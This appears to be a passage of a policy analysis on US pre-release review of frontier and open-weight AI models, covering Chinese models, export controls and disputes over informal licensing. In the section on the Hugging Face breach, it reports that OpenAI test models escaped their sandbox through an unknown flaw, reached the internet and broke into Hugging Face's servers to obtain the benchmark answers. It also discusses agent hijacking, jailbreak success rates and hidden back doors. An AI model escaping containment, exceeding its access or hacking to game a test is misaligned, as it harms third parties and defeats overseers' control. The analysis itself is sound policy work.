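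*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using a developer's previous open release as the baseline for its next one. It also identifies a problem with using closed models as the baseline. A developer might publish a model's weights, arguing that a closed model can already do the same things. If the closed model turns out to be dangerous and its developer withdraws it, the open-weight model becomes the main source of a risk that it supposedly did not increase.

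Some developers of open-weight models accept part of this reply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It recommends that pre-release tests raise an alarm at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The argument from marginal risk is strong for models that follow others but weak for the first open-weight model to gain a dangerous ability. Once several downloadable models can carry out a particular attack, withholding one more will prevent little harm, even if the total risk is high. Casper and colleagues still regard it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones, which is a reason to test that first model rather than assume the answer.

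### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the servers of the hosting company Hugging Face. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a company analysis reported by Mitchell. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models.

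At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. They ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

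Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing both on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages. They used the flaw to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

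Keeping the weights secret did not prevent this attack, which is a strong argument for reviewing closed models. The attack also exposes a gap in the June order. It happened during OpenAI's internal testing of a prototype the company never planned to release, so a review before release might not have covered it.

The breach is much weaker evidence that open-weight models are safe. OpenAI caused it with models it had made less likely to refuse requests, and anyone can do the same to a model they have downloaded. The best open-weight models were also less capable at the time, which may be why none had done anything similar. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which nobody could do with published weights.

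The record of incidents is also uneven. OpenAI could connect its models to the attack because it ran them on its own systems and kept records. If a criminal had used a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have learned which one. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. The recorded cases of at least one kind of harm, the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined, do involve open models.

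OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's servers. Cato mistakenly attributed the attack to Anthropic's Claude and described the target as Hugging Face's open-weight models. Those errors don't undermine its point that flexible models are valuable to defenders.

### What people gain from open weights

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is the clearest recent example of the benefit to defenders. A closed developer can offer something similar by relaxing its safeguards for approved security teams, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the breach. But a company has to arrange this access before an attack, and it may still have to send sensitive data outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own equipment, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

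Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If it had held the weights back for a 30-day review, they would have appeared on 16 July, after the attack was over, and Hugging Face would have had to use an older model. Early access for trusted partners could have prevented this, but only if officials had thought to include Hugging Face.

Open release also benefits researchers. Some work on how models reason internally requires access to the weights, and AISI uses open-weight models for part of its safety research. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research requires more than the weights. For example, a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source also needs the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

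Open weights can help hospitals and banks keep their records private, and can serve people whom the large developers neglect. Tse and colleagues mention speakers of less common languages and people in places without a reliable internet connection.

Open-weight models can save users a lot of money. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. On another set of tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Low prices also help attackers, and users save money only when the cheaper model can do the task.

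Open weights also protect customers from decisions by the developer or the government, because weights they have already downloaded keep working. If a company builds its product on a closed model, the developer can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. The government can interrupt access too, as it did in June when export controls cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from Claude Mythos 5.

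The gain in independence has limits. If many products rely on the same few open-weight models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that open models would do little to reduce concentration among makers of specialised chips. Nvidia, which led the July letter, is the largest of these chipmakers.

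These benefits count heavily against a ban. They count less against a voluntary test, which in most cases would delay them by a few weeks and would remove them only if a developer decided not to publish after seeing the results. A new open-weight model that adds little risk because similar models are already available will often add little benefit for the same reason. Defenders and researchers gain most from releases that advance what open-weight models can do, and those releases are also the ones most worth testing.

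### The cost to small developers

Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that a crackdown on open weights would be bad for "little tech", The Straits Times reported. A voluntary review would be much milder than a crackdown, but it could still burden a small company more than a large one.

The most obvious drawback of review is delay. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users 30 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and planned to publish the weights within 41 days of that release. If a review had delayed GLM-5.2 by 30 days, the model would have lost almost three-quarters of its time as the strongest hacking model that anyone could download. Google or OpenAI can withstand a month's delay to one product. A start-up with a single model has to keep paying its staff and computing bills during the delay, and may need the release to attract customers or investors. It could lose less time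 by running its own final checks during the review, but only if it knew early enough that the government would want to see the model.

The August framework's reported security rules for models under review could be harder to manage than the wait. A large laboratory already has most of the necessary controls, because its weights are its main asset. A university group might have to keep students and outside collaborators away from their own project for a month. Some research projects publish partly trained versions of a model during training, and they could hardly keep the final version secret without changing how they work.

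The test may be expensive if it includes harmful fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a million-dollar budget. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's whole Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. If a small developer had to match the attacker's budget, the test could add a sixth or more to the computing cost of a model of that size.

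A capability threshold would exempt most small developers from review, because very few of them train models close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, to avoid burdening the rest. A university that trains a model for medical records or a minority language would not have to submit it.

A small security company could still pass the threshold by fine-tuning a strong published model on hacking. An absolute threshold would also cover more small developers each year if officials never revised it. Because the threshold is classified, developers near it cannot tell whether they are covered without approaching the government. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". That uncertainty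 may be a greater burden than the test for a company without lawyers in Washington.

Many more start-ups use open-weight models than train frontier ones. A review would delay their access to better models, but they could keep using the ones they already had.

The government could remove much of the burden on developers that train or modify strong models. CAISI could publish a short unclassified test that developers could use to check whether their models are near the threshold, and it could carry out the expensive fine-tuning itself for companies below a certain size. It could also clear a model quickly if equally capable weights were already available. None of these measures requires exempting companies like Nvidia or Meta, which can afford the review, merely because they publish their weights.

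## Chinese open-weight models and a review that reaches only American developers

Nvidia and Meta could afford a review, but their Chinese competitors would not face one, and many opponents of including open-weight models rely on this point. They argue that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and that their developers will not submit them to a voluntary American review. In their view, including open-weight models would therefore delay American releases without addressing the main source of risk.

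The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes the central point that foreign open models will stay available whatever Washington requires of American developers. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner adds that if Washington restricted American open models, countries that want their own AI would build on Chinese technology instead. Both argue against restrictions, not against a voluntary test.

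### What the review would miss and what it would delay

The claim about the strength of Chinese open-weight models is correct. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of the best American open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Z.ai and its Chinese competitors on 20 November. According to the committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview.

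The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier, so the finding implies a lag close to those testers had already measured. The finding matters mainly because people can now download an ability that alarmed the White House in April.

The committees also describe a case of real harm, in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a period of days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source network security testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it.

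The claim that Chinese companies won't cooperate is also sound. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Another source told Axios that American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, which Chinese companies do not care about. Some Chinese developers take their own precautions, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from its training data, but American officials have no part in those decisions.

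The claim about delay is weaker because it assumes that the review would cover American models that trail Chinese ones. Officials could review only open-weight models with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model already has, and so could exempt an American model that only matched Z.ai's. The review would then delay an American release only if the model surpassed every Chinese one in some dangerous ability, which would make it the main new source of risk.

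No American open-weight model is in that position today, so including them in the review would do little harm and little good. That could change, because the White House, the House committees and Nvidia all want American developers to lead in open weights. If they succeed, reviewers will have more to examine. Chinese laboratories could also download a leading American model and build on it, which is another reason to test it before release.

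The review could reach some Chinese technology indirectly. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that some of the year's largest American open releases are built on Chinese models. If an American company trained a Chinese model further and the result crossed the threshold, the company could submit it even though the original developer never would.

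The argument from competition also applies to closed models, because if a month's delay helps Chinese companies, it helps them against Anthropic and OpenAI too. On safety, an article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that any good reason for the government to supervise controls on closed models applies to open ones. Defenders of the exemption can reply that customers waiting for a leading closed model have no Chinese equivalent to switch to, whereas a delayed American open-weight model competes with Chinese models that are as good or better. This difference is real, but it applies mostly to the American models that a well-designed threshold would exempt anyway.

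### Testing Chinese models after publication

American officials can test a Chinese model without its developer's permission once the weights are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers for its assessment. Irregular also tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it hosted itself. Testers who have the weights can remove a model's refusals and train it further. The June order does not guarantee that they can do either with an American model.

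CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models besides its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute. In the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI developed from 285 existing challenges. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker.

| Evaluation | Models | Capability | Security and political content |
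|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents using US frontier models |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test (GPT-5: 65.6%) | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
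| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond (GPT-5.5: 71%) | No results in the published summary |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond (GPT-5.5: 70.5%) | No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded |

The early security results were poor. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. GLM-5.2 did considerably better, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak, although it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models. It withstood more of CAISI's automated hijacking attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

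Chinese and open-weight models therefore do not inevitably have poor security. The Manhattan Institute notes that in CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

Some people doubt that CAISI is neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that the gap between American and Chinese models widened in CAISI's May report but stayed about the same on an independent index. In CAISI's defence, it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and its findings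 on GLM-5.2 were partly favourable.

A more serious limitation is that CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place. CAISI acknowledged that users can remove them and called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its public results do not show what GLM-5.2 can do after someone trains it for hacking or biology, although CAISI had the files needed to test this.

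Test results are still useful after a model's release. Many companies will not yet have decided whether to use the model, and a hijacking test can help them choose or add protections. Officials can use the results to judge whether the next American open-weight model would add anything to what people can already download. Security teams can learn which kinds of attack have become easier, but they do not get the head start that a private test before release could give them.

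Testing after release is better suited to problems inside the model that could harm its users. The Manhattan Institute cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Neither result shows that the developers intended the flaws, and the Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a back door in a model. But testers could miss a back door that responded only to a rare phrase.

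In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, first published by Lawfare, Uren (2026) found the House committees vague about the specific risks to businesses and noted that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees studied, told them that it treats all model output as untrusted. That precaution is sensible for any model, wherever it comes from, but smaller companies may not have the staff to take it.

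The government may also lack the staff to keep up with new releases. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the renamed office has a $10 million annual budget and no permanent director, and has not published its regular assessments since August. But the office is still doing some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new chemistry test the office helped develop, and the House committees cite a judgement by NIST, its parent agency, that Z.ai's model is the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

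### Restrictions aimed at Chinese models

American officials have several other ways to act against Chinese models. Most of them either protect Americans who use the models or make it harder for Chinese companies to train new ones. These measures do much less to stop criminals who already have the weights.

The Commerce Department's Entity List is the best-known option. A company on the list generally needs a licence to buy products covered by US export rules, and officials refuse licences by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Axios reported that Commerce had considered using the list against Chinese models, and said this would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. But Z.ai is on the list and Americans still download its models, which suggests that listing a company does not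 cut off access. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By early December, there was no public sign that it had added them.

Commerce also considered restrictions based on supply-chain security, according to Axios, but no general rule against Chinese models had emerged by December. The government has placed its strictest limits on its own systems. An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

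The House committees want to extend that ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would also remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These are recommendations from two Republican chairmen, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

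Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. Trump had not issued such an order by early December 2026. Hosting rules would most affect the largest models. But no company can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so the proposal might effectively ban American companies from hosting Chinese models, and attackers could still rent computers abroad to run them.

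Officials also considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies, according to the Manhattan Institute. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it learns some of the same abilities. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide a user's location, to collect outputs from American models.

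In the most prominent accusation, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts were sceptical. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* argues that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for K3's strength but nowhere near all of it, since K3 was also the largest open model so far. If that is right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers but not prevent them from making strong models.

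Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes this as a trade complaint about theft and dumping (selling below cost to damage a foreign industry). Such a complaint might justify trade sanctions, but it has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. So far, the known response to distillation has been mainly accusations and warnings.

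Kratsios also accused Moonshot in July of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. It was unclear how many the government believed the company had. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, but did not say these were the chips Kratsios meant.

Officials have done more about chips than about the models. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A week later it added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. One was a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips and says it will challenge the listing, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Alibaba rejects US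 blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*). At the start of December, lawmakers were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. These measures might delay the next Kimi or GLM model, but people can run the existing ones on chips they already have.

None of these restrictions can recall files that people have copied around the world. The files are also hard to trace. The House committees point out that a company can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The Manhattan Institute counts more than 151,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Semafor calls a ban on Chinese open models unenforceable and favors preparing for a world where anyone can download a powerful model and use it without safeguards. A ban on federal use could still protect sensitive government systems, and it is easier to enforce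 because agencies can control what they buy and install.

A ban on private use would also cost American companies a lot. According to Uren, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August, and most of those models were Chinese. Even without a ban, the coding company Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A Brookings article argues that calls for restrictions usually rest on little or no evidence of a security threat, and that the way to win users back is to build better American models. CAISI's results provide some evidence of security weaknesses, but they support careful choice and testing of models more than a general ban.

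### China's draft export controls

China may restrict some of these models itself. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express.

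AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. What counts as an export is less clear when anyone can download the file. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim rules have not stopped major open-weight releases.

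If China adopts the controls, some Chinese open-weight models might go through a compulsory government check before release, which is more than the United States requires of its own developers. But Chinese officials would apply the rules for China's purposes and might not share what they learned. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing limited access, American open-weight models might become the strongest that most people could download, and it would no longer make sense to exempt them on the grounds that Chinese models are stronger.

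### What the exemption suggests about official priorities

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models largely overlap. He thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies, which was probably not what officials wanted.

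Chan's reading fits the administration's long-standing support for open weights and Nvidia's access to senior officials. But the exemption is weak evidence of how much officials worry about China. Hoefer offers a simpler explanation, that a programme based on voluntary cooperation could not include Chinese laboratories and that officials were negotiating any restrictions on their models separately. In the weeks around the briefing, officials also accused Moonshot of distillation and chip smuggling. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since the briefing came less than two months before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the administration had already held back the DeepSeek listing to avoid a dispute.

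It is also unclear how high a priority open weights are. In August the White House published a 24-page national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas. *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights in the document. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission may mean little. Still, officials who want American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones will need to do more than exempt the American models from a test.

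### A proposal to exchange antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a way to both test open-weight models and encourage their release. Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

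The schedule is meant to solve a commercial problem. American companies release open-weight models irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around the next one and often choose Qwen or DeepSeek. The Manhattan Institute argues that Chinese models succeed largely on price, because many hosting companies compete to offer them. Regular American releases would create the same competition among hosts. The evaluation would also have more force than the June order's voluntary review, since a model that failed it would not be released under the scheme.

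The American open-weight models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose the laboratories' most valuable technology. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but accepts that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. That range may also shift as Chinese developers improve, because American laboratories would then have to publish stronger models to stay competitive. Evaluators would therefore need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities as well as a comparison with the latest Chinese release.

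A release schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory had to publish by a certain date to keep its legal protection, it would have a strong incentive to seek a quick pass. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a laboratory that failed a test keep its protection while it fixed the model or prepared a weaker one.

The proposal would cover only laboratories that want antitrust protection. Anthropic and OpenAI might accept the exchange, but a start-up or a chipmaker that already publishes weights would have less reason to join, and its models could remain untested. Antitrust protection might also help the largest laboratories coordinate in ways that harm smaller competitors, so the protection would have to be limited to specific security work.

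The House committees recommend a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks building American alternatives is the committees' best idea. The shared facilities could make testing affordable for small developers without an antitrust exemption, but the government would have to pay for them. Like the Manhattan Institute's plan, the initiative could persuade more people to choose American models, but criminals could still use Chinese ones.

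## Whether voluntary review departs from the policy of avoiding regulation

Adding open-weight models would bring more companies into a programme that the White House calls voluntary. If it is voluntary, a company such as Nvidia could decline an invitation to submit a model and still publish the weights. Some critics call the programme licensing, and if they are right, officials would gain an informal say over what Americans may publish, despite a policy of leaving that choice to developers.

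### What makes a programme voluntary

A company has a legal duty when a law, or an order made under one, requires it to do something and officials can penalise it for refusing. Biden's reporting rule, which the Commerce Department began to apply in January 2024, imposed such a duty. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reports that industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation. They made much the same objection to Trump's draft order two years later.

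A programme is voluntary if a company can decline it and lose only its benefits. A developer that declined the June order's review would miss the government's testing and help in choosing early partners, but would face no other consequences.

Companies may also join a voluntary programme because they are afraid to refuse. Officials may have other powers over a company, such as export controls or government contracts, and the company may have reason to think they would use them if it refused. This is hard for outsiders to prove, because a company that joins out of fear behaves like one that joins willingly. The best evidence would be how officials treated a company that refused. Without that evidence, it helps to know whether the company said it would have preferred to do something else, and whether officials had recently used their powers against a competitor.

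Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, and officials can withhold that permission. Officials could press every developer to take a test without running such a system, as long as they never held up a release.

### The administration's case and its critics

The administration can argue that voluntary review fits its policy of avoiding regulation, because the June order rules out mandatory licensing under its review provisions. In the same order, Trump credited the growth of American AI to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Testing was already part of the hands-off policy, since the 2025 Action Plan asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models. The government can also study a model's hacking skills to repair its own systems without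 telling the developer what to build.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at a conference on 4 November that the administration wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in AI companies. Otherwise, he warned, "535 legislators" (the members of Congress) might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On this view, some voluntary oversight now protects the industry from much stricter rules later.

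On 4 August, the day officials briefed companies on the framework, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had, and called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His objection carries some weight because R Street generally favours light regulation, but the framework he was judging was not public.

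The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the pressure to build more gradually. In its analysis of the June order, it warns that voluntary programmes with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. Even without any threat from officials, a developer whose model caused harm might have to explain why it had skipped a test that its competitors took.

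Ropes & Gray's forecast depends on how many companies take part, which the White House has not disclosed. Thierer's claim is easier to check, because officials intervened in the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI several times in 2026.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The instruction applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

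The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

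Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. The government cited only national security. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) attributes the order to concern about the models' capabilities. Others suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The reason matters to other developers because, if officials were worried about capability, they might treat any equally strong model the same way, whereas a quarrel with one company would reveal little about general policy.

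Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, but the public still had no official account of what had changed.

For those 18 days Anthropic was under a legal duty that came from export law, not the June order, so the White House could still describe the review as voluntary. But every developer had now seen the government take two leading models off the market overnight without a public explanation.

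The hands-off policy may have contributed to this. Just Security points out that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with only private orders to individual companies. Such orders are harder to predict and challenge than a regulation. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

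### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The controls on Anthropic were still in force when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that, because of the request, the company would first release the model to a small group of partners, The Information reported. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

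The GPT-5.6 preview opened on 26 June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed the companies and officials gave feedback. OpenAI judged that Sol, the flagship version, had not reached the "Cyber Critical" level in its safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

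OpenAI described its participation as voluntary and said the limited preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks. It also said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default".

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

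This seems right as a matter of law, because nothing in the June order prevented OpenAI from launching to everyone in June. But OpenAI chose a restricted release, which it said it did not prefer, two weeks after Commerce had forced its main rival to withdraw two models. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI did not feel free to refuse. It may also have made a commercial decision, since the restricted stage lasted only 13 days and good relations with the government are valuable.

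Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, took a view close to Thierer's in Fortune, arguing that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Iwry's description fits the export controls better than the case of GPT-5.6, in which officials used no legal power. Ball's complaint about the lack of consistent rules applies to both. A proper licensing law would at least give a company published criteria and a way to appeal.

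### Who chooses the first users

In July CNBC reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use new frontier models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these organisations themselves, through the early-access programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One unnamed source told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind. Another person said that GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of choosing them.

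A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that companies' dealings with it were voluntary. This is consistent with the main claim, because officials could let the company choose the public launch date while deciding who may use the model before then. The emails that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy support CNBC's sources, because they show officials clearing partners from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began.

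Officials' control over partners during the early stage gives them nearly as much power as a licence if the developer waits for their agreement before ending that stage, but less if it can end the stage whenever it likes. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public only after CAISI's extra tests and further meetings with officials. This could have happened under either arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell which applied.

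### The dispute over British testing

In September the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises its story. A senior American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems first and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

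Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Either American officials had already reviewed Astra or they had not applied their policy to every new model.

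The June order does not direct developers to withhold models from an ally's testers, and officials gave no public legal basis for the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic do so. According to Politico, as cited in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the companies had to choose between withholding their models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure.

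On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The request had been public for less than three weeks. It would have made little sense for an open-weight model, which AISI could download as soon as the developer published it.

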